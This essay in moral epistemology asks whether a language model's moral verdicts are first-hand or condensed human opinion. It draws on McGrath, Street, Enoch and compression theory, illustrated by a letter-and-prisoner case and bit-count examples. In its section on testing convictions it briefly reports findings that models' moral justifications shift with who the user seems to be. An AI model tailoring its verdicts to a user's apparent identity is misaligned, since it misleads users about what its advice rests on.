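Sarah McGrath's 2019 book *Moral Knowledge* starts from the working hypothesis that people can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge, and that the same obstacles can frustrate them. In a short summary of the book, McGrath (2023) describes one of these ways in what she calls the Moral Inheritance View. On this view, children naturally adopt the beliefs of the people around them, or beliefs that common practices take for granted, and can gain full moral knowledge by doing so, even if they can't give the reasons that make the beliefs true.

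The rival view, which McGrath calls the Critical Reflection Picture, holds that a moral belief counts as knowledge only if the believer can justify it. According to Luciana Ceri's review of *Moral Knowledge*, McGrath replies that people don't require this for knowledge of other subjects. For example, a toddler can know that there is a dog in the kitchen without being able to justify the belief. Ceri objects that McGrath gives no reason to expect the standards for knowledge to be the same in morality.

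Even if McGrath is right, the Moral Inheritance View doesn't establish the parity reply's second premise. A child who inherits the belief that lying is wrong may know it, but her knowledge is still second-hand. McGrath, like Hills, thinks that people who defer to a moral expert typically lack understanding. Her view does challenge the assumption that second-hand verdicts must be poor ones. But on that view, a child knows only if the adults she learned from know, are reliable, and have given her no reason to distrust them. A language model may not meet this condition, because it learned from saints, bigots and people who were joking, and Ceri doubts there is a clear way to tell who is reliable about morality even among people one has met.

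McGrath's account of experience better supports the second premise. She thinks that experience can sensitise moral judgement, refining it until it is reliable enough to produce knowledge. Comparing one's opinions with other people's helps by providing feedback. A pupil could therefore begin with inherited beliefs and develop her own capacity for moral judgement. This fits the argument of *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* that thinking for oneself isn't the same as being intellectually independent of others.

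Opponents of the parity reply can accept all this and still say that people differ from models in some other way that makes human judgements first-hand.

### Inborn dispositions

In *Where Does Moral Knowledge Come From?*, Kornblith imagines a man serving a pie to hungry friends. He cuts them roughly equal slices and himself a far larger one, and they see at once that this is unfair. Kornblith suggests that people might have inborn "fairness detectors", which are fallible but reliable in normal surroundings. Reasoning could then refine their output. McGrath leans instead towards general-purpose methods and faculties as the source of moral knowledge, according to an abstract of her project published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2014). Kornblith thinks her book leaves the question open, because her examples concern people who already have many moral beliefs.

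If he is right, some human judgements about fairness never depended on testimony. But an inborn origin doesn't justify a judgement. Someone might be born with a disposition to distrust strangers, and his verdicts on them would be no better justified for being inborn. A fairness detector is valuable because it responds to unequal slices, and a learned ability could do that too.

Models also start with some structure, and Turing compared the structure of a machine that was to learn like a child to hereditary material. Engineers chose the structure of modern models for predicting text, whereas any human fairness detector presumably evolved because it helped people cooperate. So today's models probably lack inborn moral dispositions, but engineers could in principle build them in.

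### Pain and consequences

A Georgia State University researcher quoted by the psychology news site PsyPost compares chatbots to a "psychopathic personality" because they seem highly rational and articulate but lack the emotional checks that make people moral agents. Most people also know what it is like to be burned, lied to or left out, and see what happens when they do these things to others.

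Having felt pain mainly helps explain how a person comes to judge. The woman's reason for opening the letter is the prisoner's suffering, whatever she has suffered herself. A surgeon who has never been able to feel pain might refuse to operate without anaesthetic because of what it would do to the patient. Her judgement seems to rest on the same reason as her colleagues'.

An opponent could answer that she doesn't fully grasp the reason, because she doesn't know what pain is like. Feeling would then affect what a judgement rests on, and if no program can feel, no model could fully grasp such reasons. This objection is hard to answer completely, but much of what counts in the letter case, such as the promise and the years the prisoner is losing, doesn't depend on a particular sensation. At most, the objection shows that a model misses part of the reasons. Nobody has settled whether a program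 could feel anything. Training by reward is no evidence that models do, because, as Turing pointed out, one can define reward and punishment signals for a machine without presupposing any feelings.

Seeing the results of one's actions is different from feeling pain, and models have some of this experience, though less than people do. McGrath argues that experience can confirm or disconfirm moral beliefs. In one of her cases, Ted thinks that same-sex relationships are wrong, then discovers that his co-worker Fred, whom he believes to be a good person, is in one. McGrath thinks Ted can reasonably take this as grounds for changing his view. Eric Wilkinson, in a review of *Moral Knowledge*, agrees but calls it moral deference, because Ted learns from Fred's conduct what Fred thinks is acceptable. If Wilkinson is right, some of what people learn from experience is really testimony, and a model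 that read Fred's memoir would have much the same evidence.

Other experience isn't testimony. If the woman opens the letter, she may watch the prisoner walk free and find that her brother no longer speaks to her. The chatbot usually never learns what happened, though it has read many accounts of what follows from broken promises, and developers could collect reports of outcomes and train on them. Turing cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education is possible if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions, but communication in pretraining goes only one way.

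### Reflection

Some people reject what everyone around them taught them, such as the reformers Kornblith discusses, who try to persuade their neighbours that a common practice is wrong. Disagreement from most of one's peers is ordinarily strong evidence of a mistake, yet it is hard to believe that every reformer was irrational. Kornblith thinks philosophers still need to explain how reformers can be justified. Part of the explanation is probably that they see reasons their neighbours overlook. Someone who relied only on her neighbours' word would have had to give in. The ability to reflect therefore affects what a judgement is based on, which makes it more relevant than inborn dispositions.

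But reformers also work with what they were taught, as when an abolitionist extends his slaveholding family's condemnation of theft to slavery. McGrath makes this point about reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their judgements and principles until they fit together. She writes, "In moral inquiry, we never start from scratch." She also argues that reflection isn't necessary for moral knowledge, since ordinary people know that slavery is wrong without having reflected systematically. It isn't sufficient either, since someone who began with the conviction that we must occasionally kill at random could make the rest of his views fit it.

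Constitutional AI gives models something like reflection in training, because they criticise and revise their own answers. Fortune (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that its chatbot Claude needs to understand why the company wants it to behave in certain ways. But revising an answer to fit a principle falls short of rejecting the principle, which Anthropic deliberately restricts. Its principles for Claude include hard constraints, such as never giving serious help to people trying to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is supposed to keep to these even when it can't immediately answer an argument against them, and to treat a persuasive case for crossing one as grounds for suspicion, but a slaveholder could have treated an abolitionist's arguments in the same way.

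Many people have constraints like this too. A nurse may refuse to torture a patient whatever anyone argues, and few would call her judgement second-hand for that. Anthropic's constraints also apply to what Claude does, so it may still call an argument interesting, and they don't cover the woman's letter. A larger difference is that a person who changes her mind usually keeps the new view, while a chatbot that a user has talked out of a verdict will normally give the old one to the next user, because the conversation didn't alter its parameters. Developers could change that, so the difference is one of degree.

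### Answering for a judgement

The woman, unlike the chatbot, will have to live with her decision and defend it to her family. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of Delphi, reports the criticism that machine learning models lack agency and so can't be held accountable for their decisions the way people can. Tanesini, in *Intellectual Autonomy and Its Vices*, argues that the key to intellectual autonomy is being answerable for one's beliefs, and that others must recognise one as answerable.

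People probably think harder when they expect to have to defend a decision, so accountability affects how their judgements arise. It has much less to do with what those judgements are based on. An enslaved woman whose word no court would accept, and whom nobody around her asked for reasons, could still judge first-hand that slavery was wrong. She had the reason for that judgement even if she lacked a status that others should have given her.

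A model may lack this kind of accountability in principle if being accountable requires having something to lose. Chatbots already give reasons for their verdicts when challenged, which is accountability in a narrower sense, though those reasons may not be what produced the verdicts. Accountability does affect whether the woman should trust the advice, because a friend who might have to face her afterwards has a motive for care that a chatbot lacks.

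### A table of verdicts

None of these differences shows that learning from others makes a verdict second-hand. But it doesn't follow that a model's verdicts are first-hand. Suppose a programmer copies a million of an advice columnist's verdicts into a table, each next to the story it was about. When the woman types in her story, the program finds the matching entry and prints "open it".

The table's verdicts are second-hand because facts about the prisoner affect them only through what the columnist wrote. The parity reply is right that getting its verdicts from a person doesn't make them second-hand, since people get verdicts from others too. But if that reply proved that a model judges first-hand, it would also prove that the table does, which is absurd.

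The table would even pass a simple test that makes the prisoner guilty, if the columnist had also answered that version. The program would then print "leave it shut". But the table can't store every version, because a story that varies in 30 yes-or-no details has 2³⁰ versions, or just over a billion. A system that handles combinations nobody entered must be doing more than looking up answers, but it could still be applying a rule taken from the columnist. The parity reply can't rule that out either.

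### The reply turned round

Someone who is sure that the chatbot's verdicts are second-hand can agree that learning from others makes either both human and model verdicts second-hand or neither, and conclude that it makes both so. Her own certainty that promises bind would then be only what her village thought. The comparison alone doesn't settle whether both kinds of verdict are second-hand or neither is.

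McGrath gives this worry some support, since she holds that people can lose moral knowledge by learning where their beliefs came from. According to Wilkinson, McGrath argues against the philosopher Ronald Dworkin that non-moral facts can undercut a moral belief, although they can't show it to be false. For example, if you learn that your kitchen scales always read 200 grams, you lose your reason for thinking that your flour weighs 200 grams, but you gain no reason to think that it weighs something else. Evolutionary accounts of morality raise a similar doubt about any inborn intuitions.

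History gives the doubt some support. McGrath notes that countless people who fully understood the claim that slavery is unjust would have found it obviously false. David Phillips, in another review of *Moral Knowledge*, replies that Ross's principles are better candidates for self-evidence than a verdict on an institution such as slavery. It would be much harder to show that most people once denied that breaking a promise is a reason against an act. If he is right, the doubt applies more to a society's overall verdicts than to its recognition of particular reasons, and the same should be true of a model trained on that society's writing.

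Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, argues that if there are moral truths, people know some of them. That would stop the doubt from spreading to every conviction, but it doesn't show which ones to keep. A person can test a conviction by changing the case. Someone who finds that she would leave the letter shut if the prisoner were guilty, and can see why, has evidence about what her verdict rests on. Learning that her parents taught her to care about prisoners doesn't cancel that evidence, so she has better grounds for giving up the claim about origin than for giving up all her intuitions. The man who took his view of sealed letters from his grandmother, and has never tried it on a different case, has more reason to worry.

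The same kind of evidence can count against a model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' abstract principles can conflict with their concrete judgements, and that their justifications can shift with who the user seems to be. If a chatbot told the woman to open the letter when she sounded secular and to leave it shut when she sounded devout, with nothing else in her story changed, that would be good evidence that its verdict didn't rest on the prisoner. The same would be true of a friend who did this.

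## What there is to grasp, on different views of moral truth

Changing the prisoner's story can show what a verdict rests on, but not whether it is true. Suppose ninety percent of people would tell the woman to leave the letter shut. Whether they could be wrong, and what would make them wrong, depends on what moral truth is, and philosophers have never agreed about that. So "grasping moral truth rather than reporting consensus" means different things on different theories, and on one or two of them it means very little.

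### Truths that cause nothing

Moral realists hold that moral claims are true or false, that some are true, and that their truth is what the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau calls stance-independent. Singh explains this as independence from the attitudes, preferences and opinions of any person or group. A person's depravity can still depend on their own attitudes. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, points out that Hitler would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. For a realist, though, his depravity doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about whether attitudes like his are depraved.

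Robust realists, who include Shafer-Landau, Enoch and Huemer, add that moral facts are not natural facts and cause nothing. On their view, the prisoner's innocence can cause a witness's change of heart, but the wrongness of leaving him in prison can't cause anything. This theory separates truth from consensus most sharply, since all hundred people could be wrong about the letter.

Moral realism also raises a problem about access, which Enoch (2010), a realist himself, treats as serious in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*. An astronomer's beliefs about the Moon agree with the Moon because light from it reaches her. On the realist view, moral facts have no such effect on people, and people's beliefs don't create them in the way that a chess federation's decisions create the rules of chess. Yet realists think that many moral beliefs are true, so they need to explain why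 those beliefs match the facts.

On robust realism, the woman has no causal contact with moral facts, so a lack of such contact can't be what separates a language model from her. This answers the objection, which people sometimes raise, that a model has only text and no contact with moral reality.

### Street's evolutionary argument

Street turns the access problem into an argument against realism about value in general, of which moral realism is a part.

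1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value.
2. Either this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths that realists believe in, or it had something to do with them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, most of what people value is probably mistaken, unless there has been an enormous coincidence.
4. If it had something to do with them, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp these truths, and that is a poor scientific explanation.
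5. So realists can't give a satisfactory account of how evolution and the truth are related.

To support the premise about natural selection, Street lists judgements that people accept almost everywhere, such as that one owes more to one's own children than to strangers, and that a kindness is a reason to return it. These are the judgements one would expect if selection had shaped them. She thinks people inherit basic tendencies to feel that something is called for, rather than whole judgements, and that these tendencies influence the judgements they reach later. If humans had evolved like lions, she suggests, males might have felt that circumstances often demanded killing another male's young, and their considered morality would have been very different.

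Street argues that if natural selection has no relation to the truth about values, people are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer. The boat could end up there, but only by luck. A realist may answer that people can correct their course by reflecting. Street replies that reflecting on values means testing some value judgements against others, so if the original judgements were mostly mistaken, the judgements used to test them are mostly mistaken too.

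Suppose instead that selection favoured people who could grasp moral truths. Noticing a predator helped because the predator might eat you, but it is much harder to see how noticing a fact that causes nothing could have helped. Street's rival explanation is that moral judgements were useful because of what they made people do. Ancestors who thought they should care for their children did so and left more descendants, whether or not the thought was true. This explanation doesn't need independent moral facts, and it also covers the widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse, which many people now think is a mistake. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. But for robust realism in particular, Street's question of how noticing something with no effects could help is very hard to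 answer.

She says her argument depends on the evolutionary story being roughly right. Psychologists disagree about how much of morality is inborn, but this matters less because she thinks one could build a similar dilemma from any cause that has extensively shaped people's values.

Some realists avoid the question about effects by identifying moral facts with natural ones. If the wrongness of leaving the man in prison is some fact about suffering and desert, it has effects, and people who write about prisons have recorded many of them. Street answers that people would still need to have learned which natural facts are the moral ones, and that natural selection would have influenced their opinions about that too. Williamson replies to her in his 2025 book *Good as Usual*, and Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, objects that even if people know many mind-independent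 truths about what they ought to do, knowing them doesn't settle what to do.

### Enoch's third factor

Enoch proposes that moral beliefs agree with moral truths because a third factor connects them, much as public holidays could explain why two bakeries at opposite ends of a town sell out on the same days, though neither affects the other. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) sets it out, that factor is survival. Selection pushed people towards beliefs that helped them survive, and survival is at least somewhat good, so many of the beliefs that selection favoured, such as the belief that one should feed one's children, will also be true. Nobody had to detect a moral fact for this to happen. If Enoch is right, Street was wrong to claim that the only relation a realist could assert was one in which people's attitudes tracked the truth.

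The weak point in Enoch's argument is the premise that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in question. Street imagines creatures who evolved like social insects and valued an individual's life only for its use to the community. Their philosophers could start from that value and conclude, by Enoch's reasoning, that evolution had led them to the truth, but they and the human realists can't both be right.

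A defender can reply that people always have to use a faculty to explain why it is reliable, as when scientists use their eyes to study eyesight. That is fair, but bad eyesight eventually makes people walk into things, and nothing comparable would reveal the insect philosophers' mistake. Enoch's proposal explains how human moral beliefs could be mostly true if the realist's starting points are right, but it gives little independent reason to think that they are.

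### What a model would inherit

Street sets two conditions for extending her dilemma to another cause of moral judgements. The cause must have shaped the judgements extensively, and there must be a better explanation of them than that they track the truth. Training meets both conditions. The best explanation of why a model's answers favour keeping promises is that people wrote in favour of it and raters liked such answers.

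A model's verdicts track human opinion. If Enoch is right about people, this gives the model an indirect link to moral truth, because selection influenced what people value, people wrote accordingly, and the model learned from what they wrote. The model has no obvious link of its own, because selection for survival never acted on it, and pleasing raters isn't plausibly good in the way that survival is. If human opinion has no link to moral truth, learning from human opinion can't supply one.

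The model would inherit errors too, though not necessarily all of them. Suppose the majority of people are right about 80% of a set of yes-or-no moral questions, and a model agrees with the majority on 90% of them. If it departs from the majority equally often where they are right and where they are wrong, it will be right on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. If it departs only where they are wrong, it will be right on 90%, and if only where they are right, on 70%. Learning from people therefore does not limit how accurate a model can be. But to do better than people, it would have to depart from them mostly where they are wrong, and on robust realism no signal from the moral facts could guide it to those cases.

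Consistency might guide the model instead. If most of the moral judgements in the text are true, a judgement that conflicts with many others is more likely to be false. A model could in principle find such conflicts, as reformers did when they argued that accepting slavery was inconsistent with condemning theft. Street's point about reflection applies equally to the model and the reformers, since comparing judgements helps only if enough of them were true to begin with. It would help least with errors that people share nearly everywhere, such as giving outsiders' interests too little weight. Enoch's explanation doesn't cover that error, because neglecting outsiders may well have helped people survive.

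On robust realism, a model could grasp a moral truth in roughly the way a person could. Its true moral belief would be based on its understanding of the claim or on the facts that make the claim true. Neither the model nor the person could compare the belief with the moral facts themselves.

### Truth as improved opinion

Constructivists hold that moral truth depends on what people value, though not simply on what they currently think. In Street's example of such a view, people have a reason to do something if they would judge that they do once their judgements were in reflective equilibrium. Evolution then poses no special problem, because it helped to give people their starting values, and the truth is whatever those values support after scrutiny. Consensus can still be wrong, because the views people hold can differ from the ones they would hold after scrutiny. Someone who thinks that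 outsiders matter less is mistaken if he would give up that view on reflection.

Suppose most of the hundred people would leave the letter shut because they believe a broken promise torments the dead. If they would change their minds on learning that it doesn't, a constructivist can say they are wrong by their own standards. Now suppose they know all the facts, have thought hard about them, and would still put the promise before the prisoner. A realist can say they are wrong even then, but a constructivist like Street has to say they are right about what they themselves have reason to do.

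On this theory, human writing is a much better source. It records the values that moral truth depends on and many people's attempts to make those values consistent, so a model that worked out what the values support would find moral truths, not just evidence of them. But on Street's version, moral truth depends on each person's own values. A model advising the woman would have to work from hers, and what most writers think about deathbed promises might not help.

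Other constructivists want moral answers that are the same for everyone. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* summarises Christine Korsgaard as arguing that anyone who acts at all is committed to Kant's categorical imperative, the requirement to act only on principles one could will as universal laws. On this view, grasping a moral truth would mean seeing what that commitment requires. A model might work this out without being an agent, just as someone who never plays chess can work out that a move is illegal.

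### Expressivism, relativism and error theory

Expressivists hold that to call an act wrong is to express an attitude such as disapproval, not to describe a fact. They can still distinguish condemning an act from reporting that most people condemn it, since someone can condemn what everyone else accepts. Grasp would mean having the right attitudes because of features of the case, such as the prisoner's innocence. If a model has no attitudes, then on this theory it makes no moral judgements, even when it prints "that would be wrong".

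Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false relative to a group's standards. The simplest version takes those standards to be whatever most members accept. An accurate report of the right group's consensus then states a moral truth, which leaves little difference between condensed testimony and first-hand judgement. Members can still misapply their standards, as when they don't know that a prisoner is innocent. A model trained on writing from many societies might also blend their standards into a set that no group holds.

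Error theorists, of whom J. L. Mackie is the best known, hold that moral claims are meant to describe moral facts but that there are no such facts, so every claim that an act is right or wrong is false. On this view, a model or a person can grasp only the non-moral facts, such as what prison does to people. A model that only reported consensus would be more accurate than one that judged for itself, because "most people think this act is wrong" can be true.

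### Does unease about deference count against realism?

People's discomfort about moral deference might be evidence about which of these theories is right. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, argues that if some moral facts are hard to see, some people should be better placed than others to see them. Relying on their word should then seem no odder than relying on a geographer who tells you that Tartu is in Estonia, yet it seems odder. Theorists who deny that there are independent moral facts can easily explain this, since on their view the adviser has nothing to be an expert about. McGrath considers this a formidable puzzle for realists, not a refutation of realism.

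One familiar explanation of why moral deference seems suspicious, which *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes to McGrath, is that it leaves people without understanding. The paper's counterexample is a case in which a neurosurgeon will erase your memory of the decision afterwards. Whether or not you defer, you will end up without understanding, yet deferring still seems suspicious.

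The paper gives realists a different answer by explaining people's unease about moral deference as unease about deferring to someone no better placed than themselves. McGrath sets aside cases in which the adviser knows more of the non-moral facts or thinks more clearly, and the paper argues that this leaves no expert to defer to. It adds that a critic who replied that the adviser has better access to moral facts would be admitting that there are such facts. This last step seems too quick, because someone arguing against realism may assume it to see what follows, and if there were moral facts, one would expect some people to be better at recognising them.

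Fileva gives a more convincing reply. In her view, people in Western societies do believe in moral truths, and they discourage deference because they think a community is more likely to find those truths if everyone exercises moral judgement. In physics, they expect to do better by leaving the work to specialists. She adds that some religious and traditional societies readily accept moral deference. This observation could also support McGrath, since people who believe that God has fixed what is right have a clear idea of what their authorities are experts about. Perhaps secular people are uneasy about moral deference because they are less sure that there are moral facts.

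The unease does not support every alternative to realism. If morality were only local custom, asking a well-informed neighbour whether to open the letter should be as unremarkable as asking which hand to eat with. McGrath's puzzle is a weak reason to be somewhat less confident in realism, because realists can explain the unease in other ways. If the puzzle did succeed as an argument against realism, no chatbot could be a moral expert in the way that a geographer is an expert on Estonia, however good its advice seemed.

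| Theory | Can consensus be wrong? | What grasp would consist in |
|---|---|---|
| Robust realism | Yes, even if everyone agreed after full reflection | Holding a true moral belief because one understands the claim or the facts that make it true |
| Constructivism | Yes, if people would change their minds on reflection | Working out what people's values, or the commitments of any agent, support |
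| Expressivism | Yes, in the sense that one can reject what others accept | Having fitting attitudes because of the features of the case |
| Relativism (simplest version) | Not about a group's own basic standards, only about how they apply | Knowing the group's standards and applying them correctly |
| Error theory | Always, if it is a consensus that some act is right or wrong | Nothing moral, only the non-moral facts |

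## Whether predicting moral talk requires learning the reasons behind it

On most theories of moral truth, grasping that the woman should open her letter involves responding to facts about her case, such as the prisoner's innocence. Pretraining directly rewards a model only for predicting text, which it might do well by matching cases by their wording or by what is at stake in them.

One argument for expecting a model to learn the reasons behind moral talk starts from the word "condensed". Ted Chiang's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (The New Yorker, 2023) compares the chatbot to a JPEG, an image file that saves space by losing detail. On that view, condensed moral opinion is a blurred copy of the original. A reply on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), prefers the comparison with frozen orange juice. On this view, training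 removes the randomness in what people happened to write, as making concentrate removes water, and adding randomness back gives a new version of the original. If people's verdicts mostly come from reasons, those reasons might be part of what remains after training.

### How prediction compresses text

Suppose two people have identical copies of a language model, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits as possible. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the best method uses about −log₂ *p* bits for a token to which the model gave probability *p*, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit. The pretraining penalty is the same quantity in different units.

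A method called arithmetic coding comes very close to that limit. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the text is "You should open it", and after "You should" the model gives "open" a probability of 0.7. Then "open" might get the stretch from 0 to 0.7. The sender divides that stretch among the tokens that could follow "open", and "it", with a probability of 0.5, might get the stretch from 0 to 0.35. At the end, the sender transmits a binary number that picks out the final stretch. The receiver has the same model, so he can redraw the divisions and recover the text. Likely tokens leave a long stretch, which takes few digits to pick out.

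Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out that training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text. A seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary compression program gzip. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves a formal equivalence between good next-token predictors and good compressors of a certain kind. It also notes that, in practice, language models make excellent compressors, but language models built from compressors have performed poorly.

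The claim that matters for moral reasons is that a system which compresses text well must have found the regularities that produced it, and so will do well on text it has never seen. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) credits Delétang and colleagues and the researcher Jack Rae with linking compression to generalisation in this way, and credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with using compression to explain why learning without labels works.

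Applied to morality, the argument is that a well trained model will have learned the reasons behind moral verdicts, meaning how the verdicts depend on morally relevant features such as whether someone would be hurt. People have written down an enormous number of verdicts, but these mostly depend on a modest number of such features. Stating how they depend on those features takes far fewer bits than listing the verdicts, and training favours whatever takes fewer bits.

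### A list, a shortcut and a rule

A small example shows when this works. Imagine a clerk sending verdicts on many cases to a colleague who already has the case files. Each file records ten yes-or-no features. Three are whether the act would break a promise, whether someone will otherwise suffer serious harm, and whether nothing else would prevent that harm. The other seven cover things like whether money changed hands. Every verdict follows one rule: the act is wrong if it breaks a promise, unless it is the only way to prevent serious harm.

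The clerk could send a list. If "wrong" and "all right" are about equally common, that costs one bit a verdict.

He could send the rule instead. There are 120 ways to choose three features out of ten, so identifying the three takes about 7 bits (log₂ 120). Three yes-or-no features have eight combinations, and stating the verdict for each takes another 8 bits. The total is about 15 bits, however many cases there are.

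The clerk could instead send a shortcut that calls the act wrong whenever the word "promise" comes up. Naming one of the ten features, and whether it marks an act as right or wrong, takes about 5 bits. If the shortcut is right in about 95% of cases, the clerk also has to send corrections, and the shortest code for them averages 0.95 × −log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × −log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits a case.

| Verdicts to send | List | Shortcut | Rule |
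|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 bits | 6.4 bits | 15 bits |
| 20 | 20 bits | 10.7 bits | 15 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 33.6 bits | 15 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 291 bits | 15 bits |

The message is shortest with the list for up to seven cases, with the shortcut for 8 to 34, and with the rule for 35 or more. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (2026) calls a message like the clerk's a two-part code, with one part for the model and one for the data given the model. A model that takes more bits to describe shortens the whole message only if it saves more than those extra bits on the data.

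The shortcut gives the wrong verdict on the woman's letter, since she is one of the 5%. The rarer such exceptions are, the more cases it takes before the rule gives a shorter total description than the shortcut. If they made up one case in a thousand, the shortcut's errors would add only about 0.011 bits per case, and the rule would need nearly 900 cases to overtake it. If the files contained no exceptions, it never would. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) makes the same point about a puzzle in which the intended rule checks whether two points lie exactly opposite each other on a loop, while the shortcut checks only whether they are connected. When every connected pair in the training data is also opposite, no amount of such data favours the intended rule over the shorter shortcut.

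So compression favours learning a reason where people have written a lot and where the reason often supports a different verdict from the one suggested by the words that usually go with it. People seldom write about cases like the letter, but the clerk's rule doesn't mention letters or prisons, so more common stories are also evidence for it, such as one about a man who missed his daughter's recital to drive a neighbour to hospital. A model that pools all such cases may have plenty of evidence for the rule, but one that treats recitals and letters separately will not.

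Compression finds the rule behind people's actual verdicts, including their biases. Suppose the writers excuse breaking a promise to save someone only when that person isn't a foreigner, and that this changes the verdict in one case in a hundred. A rule that uses four features takes about 24 bits to state, 9 more than the unbiased rule. Leaving the bias out adds about 0.08 bits per case, so after a little over 110 cases the biased rule gives the shorter description. A model that ignored nationality would be fairer but would predict the verdicts less accurately.

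### Does training charge for length?

The clerk has to pay to send his rule, but a model's developers fix its number of parameters in advance, and training penalizes only errors in predicting the text. It is therefore not obvious why training would favor a short rule.

Limited space doesn't force a model to learn the reasons behind moral verdicts, because it could store a very long list of the verdicts themselves. Delétang and colleagues counted two bytes for each parameter, which makes their Llama 2 model 14 times the size of the gigabyte it compressed. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) correctly replies that the model's size becomes negligible over a large enough body of text. Spread over the 5.9 trillion tokens that Ettinger and colleagues used, a model of that size comes to about a fiftieth of a bit per token, so it can't have stored the text. But moral verdicts are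 a tiny part of the text. If Delphi's 1.7 million training judgements were each a plain yes or no, the answers would take up 1.7 million bits, and the same model could hold them more than sixty thousand times over.

A list of past verdicts doesn't help with the next case. Suppose the clerk's colleague has to guess each verdict before he hears it, and is penalised according to how surprised he is. If he only memorises verdicts, he keeps getting a penalty of one bit for every new case, but if he works out the rule, the penalties eventually stop. Information theorists call this prequential coding. A model in pretraining is in much the same position, because it predicts each batch of text before it is trained on that batch. The difficulty of a rule is then the total penalty a learner builds up before it has learned the rule. Rules that a network learns quickly are easy for it, whether or not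 a person would find them simple.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks switch from shortcuts to rules when bit counts predict they will. They trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, but its colour also usually, though not always, matched the answer, much as "promise" goes with "wrong". The networks learned to go by colour from small training sets and by shape from larger ones. The researchers estimated beforehand how large the training set would have to be for each switch, and across all their set-ups the estimates and the observed switches had a correlation of 0.976. The switches were gradual, though, and the networks relied partly on both features in between.

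This is good evidence that the clerk's arithmetic describes something real, but it comes from small pictures with cleanly separated features. Features in text aren't labelled, so a model has to recognise from "the DNA cleared him" that a man is innocent before it can use his innocence to predict anything. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the new data a network needs to learn a complex rule, because the network has already absorbed structure from varied data. Recognising innocence helps predict how a trial report continues and what a character's mother will say, so a language model would probably have to learn to do it anyway. By the time it reaches verdicts about promises, it may already have learned much of what the rule requires.

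Evidence from language models trained on contradictory text is less encouraging. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared with a right answer and a wrong one. If bit counts governed what the models learned, they should have favoured the right answer more strongly when the false rule took more bits to state. Krestnikov built false rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 arbitrary numbers. The share of probability on the right answer didn't rise with the length of the false rule. It was 55.6% for the shortest and 51.3% for the longest, while a model that copied the frequencies in its training text would give 50%. Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim to have found a compression mechanism and now treats compression as the motivation for the work. The models were small and a single author did the experiments,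 so the results don't refute the argument, but they do mean that a bit count isn't a reliable guide to what a model learns about morality.

### Many speakers

The clerk's verdicts all came from one rule, but human writing comes from many people who follow different ones. Suppose half of the verdicts come from a columnist who holds that promises to the dead are absolute and half from another who makes an exception for serious harm. Where they disagree, a model that uses only the facts of the case can do no better than an even guess, which gives a loss of one bit. A model that can also identify the columnist from the style has a loss close to zero. So the best predictor models which writers give which verdicts.

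Marty and colleagues found this pattern too. In another set-up, the pictures came from several sources, each with a different link between colour and answer, and each picture carried a small pattern of dots that identified its source. As the data increased to a moderate amount, the networks came to rely on the digit's shape, which determined the answer. With much more data, they moved away from shape, learning the dot patterns and using them to do better than shape alone allowed.

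A very good predictor of moral talk would therefore not settle on one set of reasons. It might learn both columnists' rules well, much as a novelist can write a devout aunt and a secular nephew and have each respond correctly to a new situation. That is more than restating what the columnists said. But the novelist also has her own view about the letter, and it isn't clear that a predictor does. Its verdict would depend on who seems to be speaking, given the conversation so far, which would explain why some models' justifications shift with who the user seems to be.

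In *The Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle* (proceedings of IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI*, 2025), Luca Rivelli draws the stronger conclusion that no machine could learn an ethics from data alone. He gives three independent reasons. The first is David Hume's point that no description of how things are entails a claim about how they ought to be. Rivelli thinks this holds even when the data are moral texts, because a model treats "lying is wrong" as a fact about which words people use, and because a library of conflicting moral theories gives no basis for choosing among them. The second comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no learning method beats another when averaged over all conceivable problems. A method therefore succeeds only through some built-in bias, and he says that in ethics this bias will encode moral assumptions. The third is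 that applying a principle to a real situation requires listening to the people affected, though he admits that this constraint is weaker than the others.

Rivelli's claim about "lying is wrong" assumes what the compression argument disputes. If the most efficient way to predict which acts people call wrong is to track who gets hurt, the model has learned more than a pattern of words, though only about what people call wrong. His point about bias also proves less than he wants it to. A preference for rules that are quick to learn is a bias, but the same bias helps with text about chess, and nobody chose it for its moral content. It can still have moral effects, because it favours shortcuts where exceptions are rare, which harms people in rare situations. His example is a hospital program that flags a patient as high-risk only above a probability of 0.8. Whoever sets that threshold decides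 how many missed illnesses to accept for each bed saved.

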